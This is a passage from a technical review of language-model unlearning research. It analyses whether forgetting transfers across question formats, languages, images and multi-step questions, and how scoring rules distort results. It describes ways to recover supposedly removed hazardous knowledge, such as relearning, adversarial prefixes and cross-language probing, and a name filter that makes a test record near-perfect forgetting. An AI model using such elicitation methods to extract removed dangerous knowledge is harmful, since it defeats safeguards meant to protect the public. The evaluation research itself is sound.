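Refusal tuning has the largest raw drop on direct questions, but the probability of correct answers on the retain set also fell by 48%, so only 10 of the 58 points are specific to the target. Ye and colleagues saw these models refuse questions unrelated to the person, and suspect that the training taught them to refuse a type of question more than a topic. On multiple choice, where it is harder for the model to refuse, almost no target-specific effect remains.

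Gradient ascent and NPO look better after the subtraction. Both have a specific effect in every format, which is discriminant evidence. But the effect is about three times as large for direct questions as for letters or spelled answers, so the convergent evidence is weak. A developer who reported results only for direct questions would overstate what the model had lost.

The Mistral results are less regular. Gradient ascent and NPO had specific effects of 24 to 26 points on direct and fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 2 to 3 points on multiple choice. On fill-in-the-blank questions, refusal tuning cut the probability of correct answers by 24% on the forget set and by 35% on the retain set, which the model should have kept.

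### Where zero lies on each scale

The same loss of knowledge will look smaller in multiple-choice questions than in fill-in-the-blank questions, because a model can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. If ORT's multiple-choice questions have four options, guessing would score about 25%. Llama 3 starts at 71.5%, so complete ignorance would cut its score by at most 65% in relative terms, whereas its fill-in-the-blank score could fall almost to zero.

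Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the correct letter from 71.5% to 57.2% on the forget set. That is 14.3 of the 46.5 points above the guessing level, or 31%. On the retain set it fell from 60.7% to 55.7%, which is 14% of the distance to the guessing level. The specific effect on multiple choice is then 16.6 points instead of 11.7, and the whole row becomes:

| | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled answer |
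|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, measured from the guessing level | 34.0 | 28.0 | 16.6 | 10.4 |

About 30% of the gap between blanks and multiple choice came from the difference in scale, and the rest remains. This correction probably removes too much of the gap, because the other formats also have a guessing level, which nobody has measured. A model that had never read about King could still put some probability on "author" after the words "is an American". Adjusting for that would raise the figure for blanks and widen the gap again. The correction could also err in the other direction, because a score based on probability can fall below 25% if a model inclined to write a refusal gives all four letters very little probability.

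Another check uses odds, the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of anything else. Adjusted for the change on the retain set, the odds after gradient ascent fell by a factor of 2.2 for fill-in-the-blank questions, 1.9 for direct questions, 1.5 for multiple choice and 1.2 for spelled answers. The first two formats swap ranks under this measure, but multiple choice and spelled answers still show the smallest drops.

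Spelled answers are stronger evidence than multiple choice because they offer no options to guess from, and Llama 3 starts from a similar level on direct questions (46%) and spelled ones (42%). They also help explain the gap between formats. Unlike a fill-in-the-blank question, multiple choice asks for a letter and prints the correct answer, which a model might recognise even if it can no longer produce it. Spelling changes the tokens without printing the answer, and the gap is at least as large. This supports Ye and colleagues' view that the methods mainly suppress particular tokens, at least on Llama 3. Spelled answers are a poor guide on Mistral, where general decline accounts for most of the drop.

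### Suppressing a question or a claim

If training suppresses tokens, it should work best on questions whose answers it has directly trained against. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) provide a test of this in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, though their aim was to make models forget scientific findings that later work had overturned. They took 438 claims from 245 papers in computer science, medicine and a set of retracted work, and wrote eight questions on each claim, two in each of four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank with two options, and a pair of statements where the model must judge whether each is true and whether one explains the other. They tested the questions on the base model OLMo 3 7B and dropped claims whose questions it could not answer in at least two formats.

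They then split the questions into two sets that covered the same claims, trained a model to forget one set and tested it on both. This shows whether a model that fails some questions about a claim will also fail others, but it does not separate the effect of changing the format from the effect of changing the wording.

The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning. *Gradient difference* combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The retained questions are about earlier papers that the target papers cite.

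| Model, field and method | Questions used in training | Other questions on the same claims | Retained questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, computer science, gradient difference | 94 → 58 | 89 → 88 | 91 → 84 | 59 → 56 |
| OLMo 3, medicine, gradient difference | 79 → 36 | 66 → 61 | 71 → 74 | 59 → 57 |
| Llama 3, medicine, NPO with retain training | 72 → 27 | 56 → 15 | 63 → 70 | 65 → 47 |
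| Llama 3, retracted papers, NPO with retain training | 85 → 33 | 76 → 13 | 84 → 66 | 65 → 51 |

In the OLMo runs, forgetting hardly carried over. In computer science, the model's score fell 36 points on the questions it had trained on and 1 point on the others, a smaller drop than on retained material. The model's loss on the correct answers, a more sensitive measure, shows a similar pattern. Across six runs with gradient difference on OLMo, this loss rose only 4% to 20% as much for the other questions as for the trained ones. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular questions but leave the underlying claim in place.

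The Llama runs in the lower half of the table do not fit that conclusion, since the model failed the other questions too. But its MMLU score fell by 14 to 17 points, which suggests wider damage. The rise on retained medical questions is weak evidence against such damage, because the method trains on questions from the retain set.

The scores of 13% and 15% are also lower than ignorance would produce. Every format in this study gives the model a short list of possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would still get some right by guessing, including about half of the true-or-false questions. A model that scores this badly has either stopped giving answers in the required form or learned to choose wrong ones. In some examples that Paul and colleagues present as successful forgetting, the unlearned models labelled true statements false. Training that makes "true" improbable will produce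 "false" when those are the only two possible answers, whatever the model knows.

The same effect may explain why error rates after unlearning were higher for true-or-false questions and paired statements than for multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. Paul and colleagues suggest that the latter two formats require deeper understanding and so are less affected by unlearning. A simpler explanation is that a model has fewer ways to be wrong about a true-or-false question, so suppressing one token is enough to reverse its answer.

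Token suppression can't be the whole explanation, however. Paul and colleagues took ten multiple-choice questions and put each question's four options in all 24 possible orders, making 240 versions. The base model answered 227 of them correctly and the unlearned model 114. The correct letter changes with the order, so suppressing one letter could not cause a drop of that size. The training must have affected how the model handles the content of those questions or their answers, even if the effect did not reach other questions about the same claim. Ten questions are too few to show how general this is.

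The team also tested OLMo on 50 open-ended questions after gradient difference. The average loss on the correct answers rose from 1.39 to 2.59, so the model became less likely to give them in free text. This is some evidence that forgetting carries over from closed formats to open ones. However, the test included no retained questions for comparison, and the ORT grid shows that much of a raw drop can come from a general decline in performance.

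### New wordings that still ask for words

Changing only the wording of a question seems to be a milder test than changing the kind of answer. In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) asked about TOFU's invented authors in five ways: the original question, a paraphrase, an open request such as "Tell me about [author's name]", prompts that offered partial clues, and an instruction to reproduce or guess the answer. Some of these had several templates, so 400 questions gave 4,400 answers per model.

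They checked whether each answer exactly matched the correct one and measured overlap, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. They also tested a reference model, which few studies do. The figures below are averages over the five kinds of prompt.

| Model | Exact matches | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.27% | 0.445 |
| Reference model | 0.32% | 0.304 |
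| SimNPO | 5.38% | 0.414 |
| RMU | 0.62% | 0.288 |
| NPO | 0.00% | 0.268 |
| Cascade | 0.10% | 0.043 |

SimNPO, a version of NPO without the comparison to the base model, clearly failed, still giving more than half as many exact answers as the base model. RMU and NPO ended close to the reference model, even when the prompt told the model to reproduce the answer, with overlaps of 0.330 and 0.311 against 0.360 for the reference model. Their forgetting seems to have carried over to these prompts.

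NPO does much better here than on ORT. One likely reason is that all five kinds of prompt ask for an answer in words, so they call for the same tokens that the training had suppressed. The prompts that tell the model to reproduce an answer also contain the original question word for word, which keeps them close to the training data. The targets also differ, since the models had learned about TOFU's authors in one short round of training but about ORT's real people from a great many texts.

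Yu and colleagues' method, also called Cascade, is harder to judge. It trains the model to weaken activity that is stronger on the forget set than on the retain set, to compress the internal representations of forget-set answers, and to make those answers less probable. The team treats its overlap of 0.043 as the best result in the table. But the reference model, which was never trained on the forget-set authors, scores 0.304, probably because TOFU's answers repeat much of the question and a wrong name in the right sentence still counts as a partial match. Unlearning cannot leave a model with less knowledge of those authors than the reference model has, so an overlap far below 0.304 means that the model is answering in some other way, for instance by refusing or by leaving the usual sentence unfinished.

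The same result looks worse when measured by *extraction strength*, which reflects how readily a model reproduces the target text under probing. On the model Qwen3-4B, it was 0.83 before unlearning and 0.47 after Cascade, compared with only 0.09 for the reference model. The overlap on the original questions had fallen to 0.05, so anyone who looked only at the model's answers would have thought the target was gone.

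Yu and colleagues show the problem even more clearly with a model they trained to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors. Its overlap was 0.034, lower than that of nearly every unlearned model they tested from the same base model. It still gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.95 before the training.

### Two ways to reach a chance score

Unlearning methods that score the same in one question format can score differently in another because they reach the same score in different ways. Fan and colleagues applied twelve methods to Llama-3 8B Instruct and tested the resulting models on WMDP's biology questions. They scored each model once by the probabilities it gave the four answer letters and once by its written answers, using a separate language model to judge whether the text implied the correct answer.

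Their second format, "Open-QA", is less open than its name suggests because the prompt still lists the four options, so a model can recognise the answer without having to recall it. The prompt also includes two worked examples that show the model how to reply with a letter and the matching text, as in "C. tiger". The comparison gives some evidence about choosing a letter and writing out a choice, but little about knowledge that a model must produce unaided.

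Even across this small change, NPO and RMU could have the same accuracy on letters but very different results on written answers, because they affect the model's scores for possible next tokens differently. After NPO, all four letters had almost the same score, close to zero, and the model favoured meaningless tokens. After RMU, the letters kept scores like those in the original model but in a different order. Both changes brought accuracy down to roughly 25%, but the NPO model's accuracy comes from comparing four letters that it would hardly ever write.

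The ranking of methods also depends on whether the tester counts performance on other tasks. Methods that raise the loss on the forget set, such as NPO, generally showed the most forgetting in both formats. When Fan and colleagues also counted this performance, methods that disrupt internal representations ranked first, refusal-based methods second and loss-raising methods last, because the loss-raising methods had damaged the models' general ability to write answers. SimNPO was the best loss-raising method on this combined measure, but it leaked the most in Yu and colleagues' test on TOFU. A method's good results on one test set are therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another target.

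### Changing the concept instead of the answer

Ye and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from their results. Nobody can train against every format, but all questions about King have King in common, so they change what his name leads to inside the model. Their method, rank-one concept redirection (ROCR), needs no training and has three steps:

1. Run five sentences containing the name "Stephen King" through the model and average the internal activity that the name produces in one layer.
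2. Do the same for a replacement, such as "Donald Trump", and calculate the shift that would turn the first representation into the second.
3. Alter one weight matrix in that layer so that the activity for King produces the output for the replacement. The method restricts the change to directions that play no part in processing a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia entries, so that other knowledge stays as it was.

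In the main experiments, the team edited three early layers. Forgetting one person took 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO. An edited Llama 3 named *The Art of the Deal* as King's first novel and placed his childhood home in Queens.

ROCR had the largest specific effect in all four formats on both models. On Llama 3, the forget-set drop exceeded the retain-set drop by 68.0 points for direct questions, 51.8 for blanks, 21.4 for multiple choice and 26.9 for spelled answers. It also did little harm to the retain set, where no format lost more than 8%. But the effect varied by format. Measured from the guessing level, the multiple-choice difference on Llama 3 rises only to about 32 points, and the edited model still gave the correct letter an average probability of 54%. On Mistral, the difference ranged from 51.8 points for direct questions to 16.7 for multiple choice.

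The choice of replacement made some difference. Redirecting a name to another famous person worked better than redirecting it to an obscure one, perhaps because the model has more competing facts to draw on. Redirecting it to random noise was slightly less effective. Redirecting it to a representation that triggers refusal worked best on direct questions, but the effect varied more between formats. Refusal therefore depended on the format even when Ye and colleagues produced it by editing the concept.

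It is also doubtful whether redirection counts as removal, because the method changes what the name is linked to and was not designed to erase the facts about King. A question that describes him without naming him might bypass the altered link.

Unlearning that acts on a concept can also harm performance on unrelated questions that mention it. Thaker and colleagues showed this with RMU, which disrupts the model's representations of hazardous topics. They took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the material RMU trains on. The base model's accuracy generally rose slightly, but the unlearned model's accuracy fell by 28 points, to near the guessing level. The retain-set drops in a grid like ORT's therefore depend on which retained questions the tester chooses. If none of them mention the target, the forgetting will look more specific than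 it is.

Thaker and colleagues found a related problem when they put two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A reference model invented an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model that had unlearned through DPO refused to answer either. They also tested ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about the forget set and scrambles the model's input when it finds one. ECO sometimes answered both questions correctly but more often refused both. Pairing the questions hardly affected gradient ascent, which had done worse on retained questions to begin with. DPO and ECO had sorted whole prompts into those to answer and those to refuse, more than they had separated one author from another.

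Such sorting can depend on incidental details of the question format. The standard WMDP test software introduces each question with a line naming its subject. Many of the retained subjects had "college" in their names and the hazardous ones did not, and an early version of ECO had learned to rely on that word. Without the introductory line, its classifier was right only 37% of the time, worse than random guessing.

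Thaker and colleagues built a filter that simulates forgetting without changing the model. It searches each question and answer for the full name of a forgotten author and, if it finds one, replaces the reply with an apology. On TOFU it blocked at least 99.7% of the answers about forgotten authors and none of the answers about retained ones. It would work equally well on fill-in-the-blank, paraphrased or multiple-choice questions, as long as the name appeared in the question or the answer. A tester who varied only those formats would record almost perfect forgetting, even though the model could still answer questions about every author if the filter were removed.

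## Does forgetting carry over to indirect questions, other languages and images?

A filter that searches for Stephen King's name would miss the question "Where was the writer of *The Shining* born?" Unlearning that changed only how the model responds to the words "Stephen King" might also leave it able to answer. Researchers have tried questions that reach a fact through other facts, questions in another language, and questions that show a picture in place of the name.

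### Questions that take more than one step

Researchers call "Who wrote *The Shining*?" a *single-hop* question because it needs only one fact. "Who wrote the book whose main character is Jack Torrance?" is a *multi-hop* question because the model must connect the character to the book and the book to its author, Stephen King. An *alias* test replaces a name with another name for the same person or thing, such as "Stephen Edwin King" for "Stephen King".

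In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such questions from a model's own knowledge. They asked Llama 3.1 8B about a well-known person, broke its answers into simple facts, asked about the people and things in those facts, and joined the facts into chains. They kept only questions the base model could answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The average covers twelve unlearning methods, including ULD, which subtracts the output of a helper model, and task vectors, which subtract the weight changes that training on the target would produce.

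| | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| Average after unlearning | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |

Questions that chain more facts together should be harder, because the model needs every fact. The unlearning had also reduced average accuracy on facts next to the target, such as the name of the main character in *The Shining*, from 98.9% to 61.7%. If a two-step answer needed one target fact and one neighbouring fact, and each survived independently, the models would be right about 12% of the time (0.20 × 0.62). They were right 27% of the time, so they seem to have had some other way to reach the answer.

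Shah and colleagues suggest that direct and indirect questions take different paths through the network. When they decoded the model's internal activity, the answer to a direct question appeared mainly in the middle layers. For a two-step question, the book appeared in the early layers and the author in later layers, where unlearning may have done less damage. Alternatively, the model may link Jack Torrance directly to Stephen King because so many texts mention them together. In that case, the two-step question tests a different fact from the direct question. The choice of questions may also explain part of the rise, since the team drew a separate random sample for each length.

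Using another name for the intermediate item raised average two-step accuracy only slightly, from 27.0% to 29.4%. Telling the model to work step by step left accuracy almost unchanged from the original 27.0%, at 26.9%.

Results from a later benchmark are less regular. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, compared direct questions with six kinds of indirect reasoning, using six unlearning methods on three models. In one example, the forgotten fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the model must say on which continent he held citizenship. Other questions involve using an alias, ruling out alternatives, or reasoning backwards from a false consequence. The table shows the percentage of the base model's accuracy that each method removed for Llama 3.1 8B.

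| Method | Direct | Chain | Alias | Elimination | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 69.1 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 59.9 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vectors | 59.0 | 63.5 | 39.8 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 10.6 |

Unlearning reduced accuracy less on chains than on direct questions in ten of the 18 combinations of model and method, and more in the other eight. Chains therefore don't reliably reveal more leftover knowledge than direct questions do, despite the steady rise that Shah and colleagues found.

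Elimination questions gave more consistent results for gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, showing a smaller loss than direct questions in eight of nine cases and an equal loss in the ninth. But if a question lists the alternatives and rules out all but one, a model can find the answer by logic alone, and its score will stay high whether or not it still knows the fact. Some scores rose, including Llama's accuracy on backward reasoning, which was 44% higher after a method that shifts the model's attention away from important words in the forget set. Unlearning can't have taught the model those facts, so some of the differences between columns must come from how the model handles each kind of question.

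### Does a correct indirect answer show that the target is still there?

Whether a correct answer is good evidence that the model kept the target fact depends on the fact's role in the reasoning. In the Jack Torrance question, the target (that King wrote *The Shining*) is an intermediate step, so a correct answer is fairly good evidence that the model still has it or has a direct link from Torrance to King. In the Louis Joseph question, the answer is a consequence of the target, his citizenship. A model that had lost this fact could still answer "Europe" because the name sounds French, or by guessing from the small number of continents.

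The target can also be the conclusion of an inference. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives the example of a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano but has kept the facts that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. The target is *inferable* from those two facts, whether or not the model has also *retained* the target itself.

To measure how often this happens, the team behind *Do LLMs Really Forget?* took 200 facts that each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, knew before unlearning. After unlearning, they proceeded in three steps:

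1. They asked the model about related facts from a public database, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the possible answers, and kept those it affirmed with enough confidence.
2. They joined these into paths of up to three facts leading from the subject of the target to its object.
3. They gave the collection to a stronger language model, which had to ignore its own knowledge and rate from 0 to 5 how firmly the target followed.

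Effectiveness is the average proportional fall in this rating, where 1 means the judge can no longer infer the target and 0 means no change. The team compared it with a version based only on the model's confidence in the target itself. For Llama 3 after one form of NPO, effectiveness was 0.69 on the target alone and 0.59 with the related facts included. Including the related facts lowered the score by over 30% in more than half of the 40 settings.

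Many of the largest percentage falls start from scores near zero, where the unlearning had hardly worked. In the twelve settings where effectiveness on the target alone was above 0.6, the fall ranged from 2% to 31%. But in ten of those twelve, the unlearned model also changed its answers to more than a fifth of the questions about neighbouring facts that it should have kept. This damage was part of the reason the target had become harder to infer.

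The judge's inferences vary in strength too. One model became very uncertain in its answers about whether B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The judge still inferred that the firm had created it, because the model affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. Those facts make the conclusion a reasonable guess, but a company can own buildings by many architects. On a sample of 50 targets, the judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students, which suggests that people would often make the same guesses.

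If a model can infer a fact from related facts, a correct answer is poor evidence that the fact was not removed. A reference model that had learned the related facts but never seen the target would get the same ratings. A tester can distinguish inference from retained knowledge by putting the indirect questions to such a reference model, or by choosing targets that nothing else implies. For example, a list of King's novels doesn't reveal his birth year, so a model that gives the year in reply to an indirect question must have stored it somewhere.

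The distinction matters less to a developer who wants to keep dangerous instructions from users, because the developer has failed if users can assemble them from the answers the model still gives. Preventing this means removing related facts as well, many of which have harmless uses.

### Text that builds on the forgotten material

In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction between two aims of unlearning. *Data-level* unlearning should leave a model as if it had never trained on certain texts, while *knowledge-level* unlearning should also remove whatever the model could have derived from them. They argue that developers often want the second but use measures designed for the first.

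Their test uses sentences instead of questions. They had a model repeatedly rephrase text from the forget set, favouring wordings that became more probable when the base model trained further on the forget set but lay far from the original sentences in the model's internal representations. They applied seven standard measures of forgetting to the original and rephrased sentences in 18 models unlearned with NPO or RMU.

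The average scores for the two sets differed by more than half a standard deviation in 77 of 126 comparisons (61%). The new sentences appeared less forgotten than the originals in 68 of these and more forgotten in nine. Differences this large occurred in 38 of 42 comparisons for a fantasy novel, 22 of 42 for WMDP's biology texts and 17 of 42 for toxic comments.

The disagreements show that success on the original sentences does not guarantee success on related ones, but they are weaker evidence that knowledge of the content survived. Training on a novel makes its style, vocabulary and plot more probable. The comparison also uses scores from after unlearning, so it would include any difference between the two sets that existed before.

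A preliminary experiment with fan fiction has a clearer problem. After a model had unlearned the novel, fan fiction based on it appeared less forgotten the more its sentences differed from the novel's. But the team had also trained the model on the fan fiction and left it out of the forget set, so a model retrained without the novel would still have learned a good deal about the novel's characters from those stories.

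### From one language to another

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU's questions and answers about invented authors into four languages. They separately varied the language in which a model learned the facts, unlearned two of these authors, and was tested. They used DPO for the unlearning, and a separate model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

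The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B, tested in the language in which it learned the facts. The right-hand columns show the change in score, in points out of 100, after unlearning in each language.

| Learned and tested in | Score before | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
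| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning worked almost completely in the language of the original training and much less well in any other language. Transfer between languages also depended on direction, since unlearning in English lowered scores on facts learned in Turkish by 55 points, while unlearning in Turkish lowered scores on facts learned in English by only 16.

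Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning transfers most strongly between languages that share a script and a family. In their figures, script seems to matter more than family. English unlearning carried over to Turkish, which shares only its alphabet with English, at least as well as to German, which shares both. It barely carried over to Russian, which belongs to the same family as English but uses another alphabet. Unlearning in the other languages did not affect facts learned in Chinese.

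### Lost knowledge or a weak language?

The table leaves out tests in languages other than the one in which the model learned the facts, because those scores were already low before unlearning. For example, after learning about the authors in English, the model scored only 14 on the Chinese questions, and after unlearning them in English it scored about 10. The low final score is therefore weak evidence that forgetting carried over to Chinese.

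Weak Chinese can't explain the score of 14, since a model that learned the same facts in Chinese scored 82. Most of what the model learned in English had never become available in Chinese. Before unlearning, a tester therefore needs to score the model in the test language on both the target knowledge and comparable material that it learned in that language. If only the first score is low, the knowledge did not carry over. If both are low, the model may be unable to answer such questions in that language at all. In either case, a low score after unlearning doesn't show that the unlearning worked.

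If the base model can answer questions about the target in the test language, the tester can report the share of its original score that was lost, or count only the facts it answered correctly beforehand. Both methods assume that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty, which needs to be checked separately. If the score starts at 14 and falls by 4 points, give or take 5, the share lost is too uncertain to be useful.

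Real facts usually appear in many languages, so a model may learn them several times. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, imitated this with 200 invented people and 3,800 questions in each of ten languages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on eight languages and then applied unlearning in the same eight, leaving Afrikaans and Spanish for testing only. Like *μ²-Bench* (2026), they treat each fact as a single unit with a version in every language. They ask whether a fact the model misses in one language is still available in another.

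Their *persistence score* is the share of target facts missed in one language that the model answers correctly in a second language. The average score between the eight training languages was 0.15 when NPO had to remove 1% of the people and 0.31 when it had to remove 5%. For gradient ascent, the figures were 0.46 and 0.88.

The 0.88 mostly reflects unlearning that had little effect anywhere. Hwang and colleagues also calculated how often a randomly chosen target fact looked more forgotten than a randomly chosen retained one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It happened 55% of the time for gradient ascent with 5% of the people and 91% of the time for NPO with 1%. The NPO result is therefore more informative, and it shows that even after fairly effective unlearning, about one in seven facts that failed in one language came back in another.

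That average covers one alternative language at a time, but a user can try them all. If each of the seven other training languages had an independent 15% chance of revealing a fact, at least one would reveal it 68% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the same facts are likely to survive in several languages.

Persistence was lower in the two held-out languages, Afrikaans and Spanish, at 0.10 for NPO with 1% of the people. The model was never trained on the facts in these languages and probably knew fewer of them to begin with. The persistence score doesn't adjust for this, so a lower score doesn't mean that the model forgot more thoroughly. A target fact also had only a 66% chance of looking more forgotten than a retained one, so the unlearning had separated the two much less clearly in these languages.

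Earlier work on false information offers a reason for the uneven transfer. According to *Learn and Unlearn* (2024), models answer questions in widely used languages with knowledge carried over from other languages, so unlearning in English works well for those questions. In languages with little training data, models rely on knowledge tied to the language in which they first saw the information, so unlearning has to use that language. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that unlearning in several languages together also worked better in languages left out of the training.

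Incomplete transfer is a failure only if the developer wanted the knowledge gone everywhere. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) points out that most studies don't distinguish this goal from removing the knowledge in only one language, where an effect on other languages would be unwanted.

### From text to images

Models that accept pictures can also be asked about someone without using a name. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, selected 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects that their models recognised from both a name and a picture. They wrote two versions of the question for each fact, such as "What is Taylor Swift's place of birth?" and the same question about "the person in the image". They trained the models to forget the fact with one version and tested them with both, using different pictures for training and testing.

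Before unlearning, Qwen3-VL 8B answered 85.1% of the text questions and 82.6% of the picture questions correctly, so weak vision can't explain much of what the table shows. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the forget set after training that updated all the model's weights.

| Method | Text to text | Text to image | Image to image | Image to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 55.1 | 74.2 | 52.4 | 66.8 |
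| DPO | 58.9 | 75.8 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
| NPO | 49.8 | 71.0 | 45.2 | 62.9 |
| Refusal tuning | 52.9 | 72.6 | 48.8 | 64.3 |

Forgetting carried over better from pictures to text than from text to pictures. After unlearning through text with NPO, the model responded that it didn't know the exact location of Swift's birth when the question used the name, but correctly answered "West Reading" when given a picture. Averaged over all methods, including versions that updated only a small set of added weights, the proportional loss after unlearning through text was 21.2 percentage points smaller when models were tested with pictures than with text. After unlearning through pictures, the loss was 12.2 points smaller with text than with pictures. The same asymmetry appeared in a model four times as large.

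Transfer from text to pictures looks weaker still after allowing for damage to other knowledge. The benchmark includes questions about 500 related subjects that the model should remember. The next table subtracts the drop on those questions, as in the ORT comparison, and gives the raw forget-set drop in brackets, all in percentage points:

| Method | Text to text | Text to image | Image to image | Image to text |
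|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 10.9 (30.0) | −8.6 (8.4) | 10.9 (30.2) | 1.0 (18.3) |
| DPO | 15.5 (26.2) | −1.1 (6.8) | 16.6 (26.6) | 8.2 (16.7) |
| NPO | 20.4 (35.3) | −0.3 (11.6) | 22.7 (37.4) | 9.7 (22.2) |
| Refusal tuning | 20.0 (32.2) | 0.9 (10.0) | 22.9 (33.8) | 10.9 (20.8) |

Unlearning through text worsened the model's answers to picture questions about as much for the subjects it should have remembered as for those it should have forgotten. The 7 to 12 point drop that seems to have carried over is therefore no evidence that the model forgot the target subjects. Unlearning through pictures did have an effect specific to the target subjects on text questions for three of the four methods, but it was only about half as large as the effect on other pictures.

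Liu and colleagues also included two-step questions, and forgetting again transferred only partially to them. After NPO training on text, accuracy fell by 41% of its starting value on direct text questions, but by only 24% on two-step questions, from 69.7% to 53.1%.

A picture question may work like a two-step question, since the model has to recognise the person before it can recall the fact. Training on text could then weaken the link from the name to the birthplace without affecting a path that starts from the face. Questions that describe a person in words, without a name or picture, would help test this explanation, but the text questions in this benchmark always include the person's name.

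## Can the test itself hide knowledge or supply it?

Even when the question stays the same, whether a model seems to have forgotten can depend on how its output is scored. A test can also supply the knowledge it appears to find, through extra training or text added to the prompt. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examine both problems in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* and conclude that common tests can make unlearning look better or worse than it is.

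### Two scoring rules for one question

One of their example questions asks which animal a study of chronic kidney failure used, and offers pigs, goats, rats and mice. Let q be the question, a₁ to a₄ the texts of the four answers, and p the full prompt, which contains the question and the lettered options. Under the *letter rule*, the model's answer is the letter that it is most likely to produce next:

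argmax Pr(ℓ | p), for ℓ in {A, B, C, D}

Here "argmax" means the candidate with the highest value. Under the *text rule*, the model's answer is the one whose words have the highest average log probability:

argmax (1/|a|) log Pr(a | q), for a in {a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄}

where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. The rules differ in two ways at once. The letter rule asks for a letter and shows the model all four options, so the model only has to recognise the right one. The text rule asks for words and, as Feng and colleagues define it, gives the model only the question. (Researchers who test models trained on filtered data use a similar format, the cloze test.)

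The text rule can pick a less probable answer because it divides each answer's log probability by its number of tokens. Suppose "rats" is a single token with a probability of 0.02, and "guinea pigs" is two tokens with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.9. "Rats" is about 22 times as probable as "guinea pigs", but its average log probability is −3.9, against −3.5 for "guinea pigs", so the text rule picks "guinea pigs". Without the division by length, the rule would tend to favour short answers.

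Feng and colleagues applied both rules to unlearned models after *relearning*, further training to see how easily the target returns. The relearned models mostly regained the base model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions under the letter rule, but often did not under the text rule. The shortfall was clearest for models unlearned with NPO.

At least two explanations fit this result. The further training may have restored the model's ability to match an option to its letter while the words of the answer stayed improbable. In that case, the model still has the knowledge, but the text rule doesn't detect it. Or the training may have taught the model to pick out the most likely option from how the options look, which would help only when the prompt lists them.

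The two kinds of test have also given different results in other work. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tried a training loss that lowers the score of the answer's token. It strongly prevented the model from recalling the answer but did not stop it from recognising the answer in a list. Conversely, in a 2026 study of individual neurons, the text rule detected knowledge that the letter rule had missed. Neither rule therefore gives an upper limit on what a model knows.

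The letter rule and written answers can give very different scores. Some testers put a *prefix*, which is automatically chosen text, before every question to bring out suppressed answers. With one such prefix, an unlearned model got 53.9% of the biology questions right by the letter rule. When Feng and colleagues checked the model's written answers, the score was 26.3%, and the prefix had hardly improved it. They suspect that the letter score overstates what the model knows. They may be right, but a model that could still recognise the answers and had lost the ability to write about biology would get the same two scores.

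### Three tasks, three verdicts

Feng and colleagues then compared three tasks on the open model Zephyr-7B and two unlearned versions of it, one made with RMU and one with NPO. For each of the first 100 questions in each WMDP subject, they searched for a short piece of added text that would make the model give the right answer. They counted a search as successful if the text was shorter than a limit set for that task. The table compares the unlearned versions with the base model in biology.

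| Task | What counts as the right answer | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | The right letter is more probable than the other three letters | Slightly fewer successes | Slightly fewer successes |
| Option | The right letter is more probable than every other token in the vocabulary | Far fewer | Far fewer, but a little above RMU |
| Generate | The model writes out the text of the right answer | Fewer | More |

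On the generate task, NPO seems to have made the hazardous answers easier to obtain than before unlearning. But a developer who used only the option task would report that both methods had worked well.

Results on the first two tasks differ because the right letter can score higher than the other three letters but lower than a meaningless token, as Fan and colleagues found with NPO models. The drop on the option task therefore partly reflects the models losing the ability to answer with a letter at all.

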